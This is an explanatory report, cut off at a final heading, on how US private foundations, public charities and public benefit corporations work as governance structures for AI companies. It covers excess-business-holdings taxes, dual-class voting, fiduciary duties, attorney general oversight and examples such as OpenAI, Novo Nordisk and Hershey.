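# Public charities, private foundations and public benefit corporations as ways to govern AI companies in the United States

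## What are a private foundation, a public charity and a public benefit corporation?

Private foundations, public charities and public benefit corporations are US legal forms for organisations meant to serve a mission. Private foundations and public charities are both nonprofits, but they differ under federal tax law. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a business with stockholders, created under state corporation law, very often Delaware's. Developers of advanced AI have used these forms, sometimes in combination, to raise money from investors while keeping some legal control over the business's purpose.

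Private foundation and public charity are tax classes for nonprofits, while a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a type of for-profit corporation. A single organisation is normally either a nonprofit or a PBC, but a charity can own shares in a PBC, and those shares can carry enough votes to control it.

### What happens to the profits

The charities discussed here are called 501(c)(3) organisations, after the section of the federal tax code that exempts them from income tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, lists the conditions in *Exemption requirements 501c3 organizations*. A charity must pursue only charitable, educational or similar exempt purposes. It may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. None of its earnings may go to a "private shareholder or individual". In exchange, it pays no income tax on most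 of what it takes in, and donors can generally deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

The ban on private earnings covers more than shareholders, which most charities don't have. The IRS's *Inurement/private benefit* applies it to anyone with a personal and private interest in the organisation's activities. A charity also must not serve the private interests of its creator or the creator's family.

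Lawyers call this the non-distribution constraint. A charity can make a profit, but the constraint limits what it can do with the money. Suppose a charity takes in $10 million more than it spends in a year. It can put the money into its programmes, hold it in reserve or invest it, and it can pay its staff for their work. It cannot divide the $10 million among its founders, donors or directors. If someone with substantial influence over the charity receives more from a deal with it than they give in return, the IRS can impose a penalty tax on that person and on any manager who agreed to the deal.

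A PBC with the same $10 million can pay all of it to its stockholders as a dividend if its directors choose to and its charter does not forbid it. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, Professor Dammann, who teaches corporate law at the University of Texas, treats this as the essential difference, because a nonprofit has a non-distribution constraint that a PBC, as a for-profit corporation, does not.

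A public benefit corporation pays corporate income tax like any other for-profit corporation, because stating a public benefit in its charter doesn't exempt it. A charity is exempt, but if it runs a business unrelated to its charitable purpose, it owes tax on that income at corporate rates under section 511 of the Internal Revenue Code.

For an AI company, the ability to sell shares probably matters more than the tax bill. A PBC's directors can issue stock for cash, up to the number of shares the charter authorises, and the buyer gets a claim on future profits. A charity can't sell such a claim. It can ask for gifts, charge fees or borrow, but there is no obvious way to cover the cost of large AI models from these sources. OpenAI made this argument in December 2024, when it wrote that investors at that scale of capital needed conventional equity, Engadget reported.

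A PBC differs from an ordinary company mostly in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit and to state in its heading that the company is a PBC. The directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute defines "public benefit" broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on any category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. A software company could easily write a purpose that qualifies, so the label by itself is weak evidence of how a PBC behaves.

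### Why a charity starts out as a private foundation

Congress wrote the definition of a private foundation into the tax code in December 1969. It is a negative definition, as Tax Notes' *Private foundations* points out: a private foundation is any 501(c)(3) organisation that does not fit one of four exceptions. A charity that does fit one is, in ordinary usage, a public charity. The exceptions are in section 509(a) of the U.S. Code:

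- Section 509(a)(1) covers churches, schools, hospitals, medical research organisations and similar institutions, along with charities that draw enough of their support from government or the general public.
- Section 509(a)(2) covers charities that normally get more than one-third of their support from gifts, membership fees and sales connected with their mission, leaving out money from insiders and large payments from any one customer, and no more than one-third from investments and unrelated business.
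- Section 509(a)(3) covers supporting organisations, which exist only to serve one or more public charities, have a formal tie to them and are free of control by major donors.
- Section 509(a)(4) covers organisations that test for public safety, and these alone among the four cannot offer their donors a tax deduction.

A new charity that fits an exception must also notify the IRS that it is not a private foundation. Under section 508(b) of the U.S. Code (2023), a charity that fails to do so is presumed to be one. The IRS's *Private foundations* says the deadline is generally 27 months from the end of the month in which the charity was formed. Charities usually give notice by filing Form 1023, the application for tax exemption. Churches do not have to give notice, nor do public charities that normally take in $5,000 a year or less.

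Private foundation status is also hard to end. An organization keeps it until the status is formally terminated under section 507. According to the IRS's *Presumption of private foundation status*, this holds even if the agency later decides that the organization was never entitled to exemption or is exempt under another provision.

Private foundations face stricter rules than public charities. A typical private foundation gets its money from a single family or company and mostly makes grants to others, according to the IRS's *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation*. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* says the rules are stricter because these organisations are less open to public scrutiny. A private foundation faces restrictions on dealings with its insiders, must pay out money for charitable purposes every year, and may not make investments that jeopardise its mission. Its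 stake in any one business is also capped, generally at 20 percent of the voting stock, counting shares held by its insiders. Violations bring penalty taxes, which can fall on managers and major donors as well as on the foundation.

Most private foundations in the US also pay an ordinary annual tax of 1.39 percent on their net investment income. The IRS notes that a 2019 law lowered the rate from 2 percent. A foundation with $1 billion of net investment income would owe $13.9 million. For a charity that wants to run a company, this tax is a small burden compared with the cap on business holdings.

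### Names that mislead

An organisation with "foundation" in its name may well be a public charity, as the OpenAI Foundation is. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, a corporation's name must normally include at least one word from a list that contains "foundation", "company", "club" and "syndicate", so a for-profit business could also call itself a foundation. A charity's IRS classification shows whether it is a private foundation or a public charity.

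A PBC is not a charity, despite its name. Money put into a PBC is normally an investment, and a gift to one does not qualify for a charitable deduction. Delaware law also bars a nonprofit nonstock corporation (a nonprofit without shares) from merging with a PBC.

"B Corp" is a private certificate from a nonprofit called B Lab, though many people take it to be short for benefit corporation. A company that completes an assessment and pays an annual fee can put the B Lab logo on its products. B Lab also lobbied states to create the legal form, which helps explain the confusion. Maryland did so first, in 2010, under the name "benefit corporation", and Delaware followed in 2013 with the name "public benefit corporation". The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) counts 41 states, plus the District of Columbia, that offer some version. A company can be a PBC without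 applying to B Lab, and losing the certificate would not change its legal form.

### Who runs a corporation

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter with the state, which Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation. The charter sets the company's name, purpose and classes of stock, and it can expand or restrict the powers of everyone involved. A PBC's charter also contains its mission.

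Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the company or oversees the people who do. In practice, it approves long-term plans and hires and fires the chief executive. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* divides into loyalty (acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, and not for themselves) and care (informing themselves before they decide). If most of the board has no conflict of interest and the directors acted carefully and in good faith, a Delaware court will not overturn a business decision merely because it turned out badly.

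Stockholders elect the directors, normally at a yearly meeting under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, and vote on some major transactions, but they do not run the business. The holders of a majority of the votes can usually also remove a director, for any reason or none. So whoever can choose and remove a majority of the directors controls the company, even if someone else is entitled to most of the money.

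### Profits without votes, and votes without profits

Unless the charter provides otherwise, each share carries one vote, so a person with 30 percent of the shares has 30 percent of the votes. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a charter to create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, all with an equal right to dividends. Investors hold 900 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 100 Class B shares with ten votes each. The company pays a $50 million dividend.

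| Holder | Shares | Dividend | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors (Class A) | 900 | $45 million | 900 | 47.4% |
| Founder (Class B) | 100 | $5 million | 1,000 | 52.6% |

The founder gets a tenth of the profits and can elect every director. Large technology companies have used similar arrangements. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* lists Facebook and Google among the firms that gave their founders stock with ten votes a share and sold stock with one vote or none to the public.

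Selling more shares can dilute a founder's extra votes, though. If the company sells another 200 Class A shares, the investors have 1,100 votes against the founder's 1,000, and the founder's share of the vote drops to 47.6 percent. Delaware law also permits a more durable method, which is to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. The charter could create a single Class C share with the right to elect the whole board but no right to dividends, so the investors could own all the profits. The holder of that share would elect the board however many other shares the company sold, and only that holder could remove those directors without cause.

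The percentage of a company's value that a charity owns is therefore a poor measure of its power, since a charity with a quarter of the value may control the board, while one with three-quarters in non-voting stock may have no say over the board.

### Who watches a charity

A charity has no stockholders with money at stake to complain if its directors neglect the mission. That job falls largely to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities on behalf of the public and can take their directors to court. The main thing to protect is the charity's property. Professor Dorff of UCLA told Engadget that a nonprofit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose. Engadget's reporter counted control of the for-profit business, and rights to profits from the advanced AI it hoped to build, among the most important assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. If a charity gives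 up control of a valuable company for less than it is worth, its directors may be giving away assets they had no right to give away.

OpenAI faced this supervision when it reorganised. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, reported that the company made several changes to its plan as a result of nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This is the company's own account and does not list the changes, but it shows that the attorneys general had enough leverage to alter the plan.

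| | Private foundation | Public charity | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nobody | Nobody | Stockholders |
| Tax | Exempt from most income tax; usually pays 1.39% on net investment income | Exempt from most income tax | Pays corporate income tax |
| Limit on holding a business | Generally 20% of voting stock, counting insiders' stakes | No such cap for most | No such cap |
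| Whom directors serve | The charitable purpose | The charitable purpose | Stockholders, people materially affected and the stated public benefit, in balance |
| Who supervises | IRS and state attorney general | IRS and state attorney general | Mainly stockholders, through votes and lawsuits |

The OpenAI Foundation, a public charity, controls OpenAI Group, a PBC. Taylor put the foundation's stake in the PBC at about $130 billion in October 2025. Anthropic is itself a PBC, and no charity controls it. Power over its board lies partly with its founders and partly with a trust that has no claim on the profits.

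## Why can a private foundation not usually control a large company?

Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes a private foundation that owns more of a company than the section allows. If the foundation keeps the excess shares, it eventually owes a second tax of twice their value. No foundation can afford that, so section 4943 works in practice as a ban on controlling a large company, with a few narrow exceptions.

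### Why Congress set the limit

Before 1969, a business owner could give most of his company to a private foundation, deduct the gift from his taxable income and keep running the company, because he also ran the foundation. His children could take over both. The owner also decided whether the company paid dividends, which determined whether any charity benefited.

Congress passed the Tax Reform Act of 1969 partly to limit people's ability to keep control of a business by setting up a foundation and transferring much of the ownership to it, according to *IRC Section 4943*, an IRS summary of the rules with tips for auditors.

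*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) traces two concerns to a 1965 Treasury report to the Senate. One was that managers might become so absorbed in running a business that they neglected the foundation's charitable work. The other was that a donor who also held shares in the business might use his influence over the foundation to have the business run for his own benefit.

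Foundations that already held large stakes on May 26, 1969 had 10, 15 or 20 years before they had to start reducing them, depending on how much they and their insiders owned. Some could keep as much as 35 percent permanently. These concessions don't apply to a foundation that receives shares in a new company today.

### How much voting stock a foundation may hold

A private foundation can generally own at most 20 percent of a company's voting stock, minus the percentage owned by the foundation's "disqualified persons". These are its major donors, its managers, their close relatives, and companies and trusts in which such people have large stakes. Without the subtraction, a founder could keep 40 percent of a company, give 20 percent to his foundation and vote both blocks together.

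The Treasury regulation printed in the IRS's *§ 53.4943–3* (2010) gives the example of a company with 100 voting shares, of which a foundation holds 30 and the foundation's two insiders together hold 10. The insiders' 10 percent is subtracted from the 20 percent allowance, so the foundation may hold only 10 percent and has excess business holdings of 20 shares.

A foundation can't avoid the limit by owning businesses through a holding company. It may control a holding company whose income comes from dividends and other passive sources, but the IRS treats the foundation as owning its proportionate share of the holding company's interests in other businesses, according to *Business enterprise; definition*, CustomsMobile's reprint of another Treasury regulation. In a partnership, the 20 percent limit applies to the foundation's share of the profits instead of its votes. A foundation may not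 own a sole proprietorship unless an exception applies.

**The 35 percent limit.** The cap, which still counts insiders' shares, rises to 35 percent if the foundation can satisfy the IRS that someone unconnected with it has effective control of the company. Effective control means the power to direct the company's management and policies. The regulation's test is "the reality of control," whatever its legal form.

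In a 1981 ruling, the IRS considered two companies in which a foundation and its insiders together held 35 percent. In the first, a single outsider owned the other 65 percent and could elect the board, so the higher cap applied. In the second, many individuals owned the 65 percent. They had no agreement on how to vote, and none of them had historically elected most of the board, so the IRS found that they did not have effective control. A foundation with a stake in a widely held company will therefore often be limited to 20 percent. The higher cap also doesn't help a foundation that wants to run the company itself, because the foundation must prove that someone else has effective control.

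Under a safe harbour rule, a foundation may always hold up to 2 percent of a company, measured by both votes and total value and counting the holdings of closely related foundations. This helps when insiders own so much that the normal allowance is zero. If a founder and major donor owns 30 percent of the votes, his foundation can still hold 2 percent. If it holds 3 percent, it loses the protection and the entire 3 percent counts as excess.

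A private foundation can own any percentage of a company's nonvoting stock, provided that insiders together hold no more than 20 percent of the votes (or 35 percent where an unrelated party has effective control). It can therefore own most of a company's value as long as it has few of the votes.

According to Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 201737003*, a copy of the decision from a tax research service, the IRS in 2017 accepted a foreign foundation's proposal to own all the nonvoting shares of a holding company and voting shares with 20 percent of the power to elect its directors. An unrelated trust held the remaining votes. All the holding company's directors at the time were foundation employees, and the foundation had an option to buy the trust's voting shares at market value. The IRS still counted the foundation's voting stake as 20 percent, because the trust could remove most of those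 directors at any time and an unexercised option is not stock. Other foundations can't cite the ruling as precedent, but it suggests that the IRS gives more weight to legal voting power than to day-to-day influence when it applies the 20 percent limit.

### How long a foundation has to sell

A foundation that knowingly buys more of a company than the limit allows gets no grace period. If an insider's purchase puts the foundation over the limit, the foundation must sell within 90 days of when it knew or should have known about the purchase.

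A foundation that receives shares by gift or bequest has five years to bring its holdings within the limit. During that time, the law treats the shares as though an insider owned them, so the foundation owes no excess-holdings tax on them. But they still reduce how much of the company's stock the foundation may own, so any additional shares it buys can be excess immediately. For a bequest, the five years start when the estate transfers the shares to the foundation.

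The IRS can add another five years for an unusually large gift, if the holdings are diverse or have a complex corporate structure. Under GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4943*, the foundation must have tried diligently to sell the holdings and found that it could do so only at a price substantially below market value. Before the original five years run out, it must also send the IRS and the state attorney general, or a similar official, a plan for selling them. California State University, San Bernardino's *Foundation Granted Additional Time to Sell Excess Business Holdings* (2025) reprints a recent ruling in which the IRS gave one foundation the extra time.

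A private foundation that receives a controlling stake as a gift can legally keep control for five years. It would probably struggle to extend this to ten if the company's shares are publicly traded, because it could sell them at any time. However, selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares might lower the price sharply.

### The two taxes

Once the grace period ends, the foundation owes an initial tax of 10 percent of the value of its excess holdings. The tax falls due on the last day of each tax year in which the excess continues, and the IRS bases it on the largest excess during that year. Congress doubled the rate from 5 percent in 2006. The Treasury's regulation still listed 5 percent in a copy that CustomsMobile checked in September 2026, but the statute prevails.

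The additional tax is 200 percent of the excess. A foundation owes it if it still holds the excess shares when the IRS assesses the initial tax or mails a formal notice that the initial tax is owed. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, the agency cancels the additional tax if the foundation gets rid of the whole excess within a correction period. It may also cancel the initial tax if the foundation had a reasonable cause for the excess and did not wilfully neglect the rules.

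Suppose a private foundation owns 26 percent of a company worth $500 billion. The company has one class of shares, nobody else has effective control, and no foundation insider owns any stock.

1. The foundation's stake is worth 26 percent of $500 billion, or $130 billion.
2. It may keep 20 percent, worth $100 billion.
3. The excess is 6 points, worth $30 billion.
4. The initial tax is 10 percent of $30 billion, or $3 billion for each year.
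5. The additional tax is 200 percent of $30 billion, or $60 billion.

The bill climbs quickly if insiders own shares too, as the founders and executives of a technology company usually do.

| Votes held by insiders | Foundation's limit | Excess | Initial tax | Additional tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $30 billion | $3 billion | $60 billion |
| 5% | 15% | $55 billion | $5.5 billion | $110 billion |
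| 20% or more | None | $130 billion | $13 billion | $260 billion |

In the bottom row, the foundation would owe twice as much in additional tax as its whole stake is worth. In every row, it would be sensible for the foundation to sell the excess to outsiders in time. After that sale, the foundation in the top row would have 20 percent of the votes. This may well make it the largest stockholder, but the other stockholders together could outvote it four to one.

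### What if the foundation has a special class that elects the board?

The regulation measures voting stock by its power to elect directors, so a foundation can't avoid the limit by holding a single share that elects every director but pays no dividends, as in the earlier example. In the regulation's example, a company has eight directors, three elected by one class of stock and five by another. A foundation owns 20 percent of the class that elects three. That class has three-eighths of the voting power, or 37.5 percent, so the foundation's voting stake is 20 percent of that, or 7.5 percent.

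The same method applies to the $500 billion company. The foundation owns all of a special class of stock that elects all the directors, so its voting stake is 100 percent, which is 80 percentage points over the limit. The stake is no lower because the class pays no dividends. The other stockholders' votes on mergers and charter changes don't lower it either, since the regulation disregards votes on extraordinary matters. OpenAI's Class N stock gives its holder this kind of power, but, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the limit does not apply to it.

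The tax bill in dollars is harder to work out. The ordinary shares now elect nobody, so they would probably count as nonvoting stock, and the foundation could keep its $130 billion of them. The excess would be four-fifths of the special class, which is hard to value because the shares pay nothing, but someone might pay a great deal to choose the board of a $500 billion company. If an appraiser valued the class at $10 billion, the excess would be $8 billion, the initial tax $800 million and the additional tax $16 billion. This is less than in the single-class example, but the foundation could avoid it only by transferring four-fifths of the class to outsiders, and it would then lose control of the company.

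The rule still lets a private foundation elect a minority of the board. If no insiders own stock in the company, the foundation could own a class of shares that elects one of five directors, which would put it exactly at the 20 percent limit.

A foundation might also hold emergency powers. Under the regulation, stock that gains votes only if some uncertain event occurs counts as nonvoting until then. The regulation's example is preferred stock that gets votes if the company stops paying its dividends. A charter could perhaps give a foundation's shares the power to elect the board if the company abandoned a stated safety commitment. If neither the foundation nor its insiders had any control over whether that happened, the foundation would then have five years before it had to sell, as if it had received the shares as a gift. This is an inference from the rule's wording, and a foundation would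 be wise to ask the IRS before relying on it.

### Three ways out, and why they are narrow

Section 4943 covers only a "business enterprise", and that term excludes functionally related businesses, which are part of the foundation's charitable work. The IRS lists five kinds: a business substantially related to the foundation's purpose, one in which volunteers do nearly all the work, a museum cafeteria for visitors and staff, a shop that sells donated goods, and an activity that is part of a larger group of related activities.

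A foundation set up to develop safe AI for the public might argue that an AI company qualifies as a business related to its purpose because building the models is the foundation's charitable work. The argument is weaker for sales, because a business does not become related to a charity's purpose by funding the charity's other work. The foundation therefore could not defend a large subscription business on the grounds that it pays for safety research. It would have to show that selling the product directly advances the purpose. A charity whose mission is to spread the benefits of AI might reasonably argue this, but the argument would have to hold for nearly all of a $500 billion business.

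A foundation may also hold more than 20 percent of a company if the holding is a **program-related investment**, which means that its primary purpose is charitable and that making income or a capital gain is not a significant purpose. Typical examples are investments in small businesses in poor city districts and, in one ruling that the IRS summarises, low-interest loans to blind people who want to start a business and can't borrow from a bank. According to Eldar and Ørberg, the foundation must also be able to show that it would not have invested without the social objective, and it must keep monitoring the company and report to the tax authorities.

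A large profit does not by itself disqualify an investment. But the Treasury's regulation makes it relevant whether investors who wanted only profit would have bought on the same terms, which is a serious problem for a foundation that holds shares alongside venture capital funds. A foundation has a better case if it gave an AI laboratory money early, on terms that no commercial investor would have accepted, but its case weakens if it later relies on the shares to pay for its grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that Taylor, OpenAI's chair, wrote that the company's success would raise the value of the nonprofit's equity, which would fund its philanthropy. If a private foundation said this about its shares, the statement would be evidence against its claim that the investment qualifies, though a public charity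 can say it freely.

If an investment stops qualifying, the foundation has the same five years to sell as it would for a gift.

**The Newman's Own exception.** Newman's Own is a food company that the actor Paul Newman founded and that gives its profits to charity. He died in 2008, and the foundation that received the company was nearing the end of its time to sell when Congress added section 4943(g) in February 2018. The exception applies to tax years that begin after 2017, and a foundation must meet every one of these conditions:

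- It owns 100 percent of the company's voting stock throughout the year.
- It got all of its ownership interests in some way other than by buying them.
- Within 120 days of the end of each tax year, the company pays the foundation an amount equal to its net operating income. The company may first deduct its expenses, its taxes and a reasonable reserve for working capital and other business needs.
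- No major donor to the foundation, and no relative of one, is a director, officer, manager, employee or contractor of the company.
- A majority of the foundation's board are neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a major donor.
- The company has no outstanding loan to a major donor or a donor's relative.

For example, a company that makes $1 billion after expenses and taxes and needs to keep $200 million in reserve must send the foundation the other $800 million by about the end of April.

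A company does not qualify for the exception if an investor, or an employee paid partly in stock, holds even one voting share, because the foundation must own 100 percent of the voting stock. Eldar and Ørberg describe the exception as requiring the foundation to own the entire business. The statute is slightly looser, since its ownership requirement applies only to voting stock, and a company could in theory sell nonvoting shares. But it would have to pay the foundation an amount equal to its whole operating profit, beyond the reserve. Investors could expect hardly any dividends, and it is hard to see why they would invest billions of dollars.

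The ban on donors working at the company would also exclude many technology founders. A founder who gave the company's shares to the foundation could not stay on as chief executive or even as a paid consultant.

According to Eldar and Ørberg, a purpose trust controls the clothing company Patagonia, and a separate tax-exempt social-welfare organisation receives its profits. Such an organisation is not a private foundation and is exempt under a different part of the tax code, so Patagonia needed none of these exceptions.

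### The other rules for private foundations

Section 4943 is in the same chapter of the tax code as five other taxes that apply to private foundations. Civic Source's *Title 26, Chapter 42* lists these taxes by section number. Each would affect a foundation that had sold enough stock to reduce its stake in the $500 billion company to 20 percent, worth $100 billion.

Section 4940 imposes a 1.39 percent tax on net investment income, including capital gains. If the foundation got its shares when they were worth almost nothing, it would owe about $417 million in tax for selling the $30 billion excess.

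Section 4941 taxes most deals between a foundation and its insiders, including sales and loans, even at a fair price. The insider owes the tax, as does any foundation manager who knowingly approves the deal, but the foundation does not. Selling the foundation's excess shares to the founder, for example, would expose him to the tax. If other insiders own enough of the company, it becomes an insider too, and would owe the tax for buying back the foundation's shares unless it offered every holder of that class the same terms.

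Section 4942 requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of the value of their investment assets each year for charitable purposes. A foundation with $100 billion in these assets would have to pay out about $5 billion a year. A fast-growing company may pay no dividends, and the foundation would then have to find the cash elsewhere or sell shares every year, which would keep shrinking its voting stake.

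Section 4944 taxes a foundation's investments that put its charitable purpose at risk, except for program-related investments. The foundation owes 10 percent of the amount invested for each year, and another 25 percent if it does not get out of the investment in time. Managers who knowingly approve such an investment owe a tax of up to $10,000 for each one, and those who refuse to undo it can owe up to $20,000 more. Putting $1 billion of the endowment into a speculative start-up could cost the foundation $100 million a year if the IRS judged that the investment put the charitable purpose at risk.

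Section 4945 taxes spending on lobbying, elections and anything that isn't charitable. It also taxes some grants to individuals, and grants to organisations other than public charities if the foundation does not supervise how they use the money. The lobbying rule puts a foundation that wants to influence AI legislation at a disadvantage to a public charity, which may do a limited amount of lobbying.

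### Is the limit a good idea? The evidence from Denmark and Hershey

In Denmark, by contrast, a type of foundation called an enterprise foundation may own a controlling stake in a business indefinitely. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and pays for medical research and humanitarian work, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. Eldar and Ørberg explain that European laws of this kind generally require the foundation to make sure it gets a reasonable income from the company and to give a reasonable amount away, under the supervision of a public authority.

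Standard economic theory predicts that these companies will do badly, because they have no controlling owner who gets richer when they do well and they can't raise money as easily as other firms. But Eldar and Ørberg report that Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), found strong performance among foundation-owned firms in Denmark. This weakens any defense of the 1969 limit that relies on foundations being bad owners.

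The finding does not prove that foundation ownership makes companies perform better, because founders tend to give a foundation a business that is already doing well. The best-known examples also have patents or famous brands that bring in steady income, and they did not need to raise tens of billions of dollars from investors to survive. The Wellcome Trust in Britain, by contrast, sold its drug company when the company faced heavy competition. A company building advanced AI looks more like Wellcome's drug company than like Carlsberg.

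One American study provides precise figures that support the critics of foundation ownership. The Hershey Trust, a charity that funds a school for children in need, controls the Hershey chocolate company. Section 4943 does not apply to the trust because it is a supporting organisation, not a private foundation. In 2002 the trust announced that it was looking for a buyer for the company, but it abandoned the sale after Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order against it.

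Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) used these events to estimate the cost of the trust's control. Their event study compared the share's actual return with the return investors would have expected from the movement of the wider market. Jones quotes their results in *Enterprise Foundations*. The difference, called the abnormal return, was more than 25 percent on news of the sale and nearly minus 12 percent on its cancellation. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth and left in place about $850 million in costs to the trust from poor oversight of the company.

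The rise in Hershey's share price does not necessarily mean that the existing owner was doing a bad job. Almost any company's shares jump when it goes up for sale, because buyers usually pay a premium, and part of that premium reflects what the buyer hopes to gain by combining the two businesses. Hershey is also only one company, and its share price does not measure how the sale would have affected the town where it employed thousands of people.

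Both studies measure financial performance. Neither tests whether a foundation can hold a company to a mission that costs it money, which is the most important question for an AI company and one on which there is more argument than data. Hwang and Lund (2026), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofit-run business thrives without stockholder control in industries from brewing to AI. According to Eldar and Ørberg's *Is It Really About Purpose?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), Hwang and Lund believe that such ownership can keep a company stable and committed to its purpose. Eldar and Ørberg reply that companies like Novo Nordisk and Ikea pursue profit much as their competitors do, and that the charitable work happens in the foundation, after the money has arrived. If they are right, Novo Nordisk's success is little evidence that a foundation could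 make an AI company slow down a profitable product for safety.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation may also be a poor model for a foundation whose directors run the company too. Critics of the OpenAI Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

The strongest argument for the 1969 limit is still that a 20 percent cap makes it hard for a donor family to use a charity to keep control of its company. It is less clear that Congress needed the cap to get money to charities, because section 4942 already requires foundations to pay out money every year, and Danish law addresses the same problem without limiting ownership.

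Eldar and Ørberg think Congress targeted the wrong people. In their view, outside investors are the greater danger because they want profits and can pressure a company that depends on their money, while a donor with no financial stake in the company usually shares the charity's goals. They would give foundations more freedom to own businesses for income, and require the board of every nonprofit that controls a company to be independent of that company's investors. They also say the Treasury never adequately explained in its 1965 report why private foundations should face such strict limits when other charities face so few.

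## Why can a public charity control a company, and what limits remain?

Most public charities can own every voting share in a company because section 4943, the tax on excess business holdings, does not apply to them. Other rules still require a charity that controls a company to work for its charitable purpose, and forbid it to let its assets serve mainly investors or insiders.

### The public charities that do face the cap

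In 2006, Congress extended the cap on business holdings to donor-advised funds and some supporting organisations. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives the money away permanently but continues to advise the charity on how to spend it. Section 4943, as published by GovInfo, treats such a fund as a private foundation for this purpose and counts the donor, the fund's advisers and their relatives as insiders. If a founder gives a controlling block of shares to his donor-advised fund, the fund therefore has to sell the excess within five years, just as a private foundation would.

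Supporting organisations, which exist to serve other public charities, face the cap in two situations. The first is when the organisation has only the loosest kind of legal tie to the charity it supports and does not carry out that charity's own work. The second is when the same people control both organisations and the supporting organisation accepts a gift from someone who controls the supported charity. The Treasury can exempt holdings that are consistent with a supporting organisation's purpose. Without that exemption, a founder could not avoid the cap by giving control of his AI company to a supporting organisation loosely tied to a university.

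### Charitable purpose and private benefit

A charity's tax exemption depends on an "operational test" of what it does. It must engage primarily in activities that accomplish its exempt purposes, and no more than an insubstantial part of its activities may serve anything else. The regulation that sets this test gives no percentage for "insubstantial". The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) quotes a 1945 Supreme Court decision that a single substantial non-exempt purpose destroys the exemption, however many exempt purposes the charity also has.

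A charity must do more than sell something useful to qualify for tax exemption. Prescription drugs promote health, but the courts held that selling them was not enough to make a nonprofit pharmacy exempt. A charity that sold AI subscriptions directly to the public would probably meet the same objection.

A charity may benefit private parties only incidentally, as when it pays a contractor a fair fee. This rule guards against control by contract as well as by ownership. The IRS cites a nonprofit hospital that had an independent board but signed a contract giving seven doctors control over its patients' care and the income from it. A federal appeals court held that the doctors benefited too much for the hospital to be tax-exempt. The Tax Court also denied an exemption to a Hawaiian nonprofit that several for-profit companies controlled through contracts, even though they had no formal power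 over its board and the payments were reasonable.

### The tax on deals with insiders

Unlike a private foundation, a public charity can usually trade with its insiders at a fair price. An insider who gets more than he gives owes a penalty tax under section 4958, at rates listed in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*. For example, a director who buys shares worth $100 million from the charity for $60 million would owe the tax on the $40 million difference.

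1. The excess benefit is $40 million.
2. The director owes an initial tax of 25 percent of that, or $10 million.
3. He must also make the charity whole. If he repays nothing in time, he owes a further 200 percent, or $80 million.
4. If he repays only $30 million of the $40 million, the 200 percent tax applies to the remaining $10 million, and he owes $20 million.
5. Managers who knowingly and wilfully took part in the deal owe 10 percent of the excess benefit. That would be $4 million, but the law caps it at $20,000 for the whole transaction.

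The director faces a severe tax, but the tax on the managers who approved the sale would be minor for wealthy board members. The managers can also avoid it by disclosing all the facts to a suitable professional and relying on that person's reasoned written opinion that the price is fair.

Section 4958 covers only insiders. An outside investor who gets the same bargain owes no tax under it, unless the investor has substantial influence over the charity. The charity could still lose its exemption under the private benefit rule. According to the IRS's *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions*, the agency may propose to revoke a charity's exemption in appropriate cases, whether or not it taxes the insider.

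### Directors' duties and fair value

Under state law, a charity's directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to the charity in light of its purposes. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, apply this rule to OpenAI, whose charity is a Delaware corporation. To justify a decision, the charity's directors need a reason to think that it serves the charity's purpose. Showing that it makes the business more valuable isn't enough, though a more valuable business may help pay for that purpose.

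Directors can change a charity's purpose if they follow its bylaws and state law, which typically requires notice to a regulator. Property the charity already has must stay devoted to charity. Delaware courts have gone further and held that a charity may use its general assets only for the purposes for which it exists.

Federal tax law is looser than Delaware law about changes in a charity's purpose. The IRS checks that a charity has a valid exempt purpose, but it generally doesn't matter which one, and a charity can report a change of purpose on its annual return. If a charity founded to make AI safe spent its existing money on cancer research, it could well keep its tax exemption while its directors breached their duties under Delaware law.

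The same principle applies when a charity transfers property. It may sell its patents, its shares or its control of a company, but it must get fair market value. If it gives a business patents worth $100 million and receives shares worth $70 million in return, it has in effect donated $30 million to the business's other owners. If the charity dissolves, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another 501(c)(3) charity or to a government for public purposes.

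### Why it matters whether the business is a corporation or a partnership

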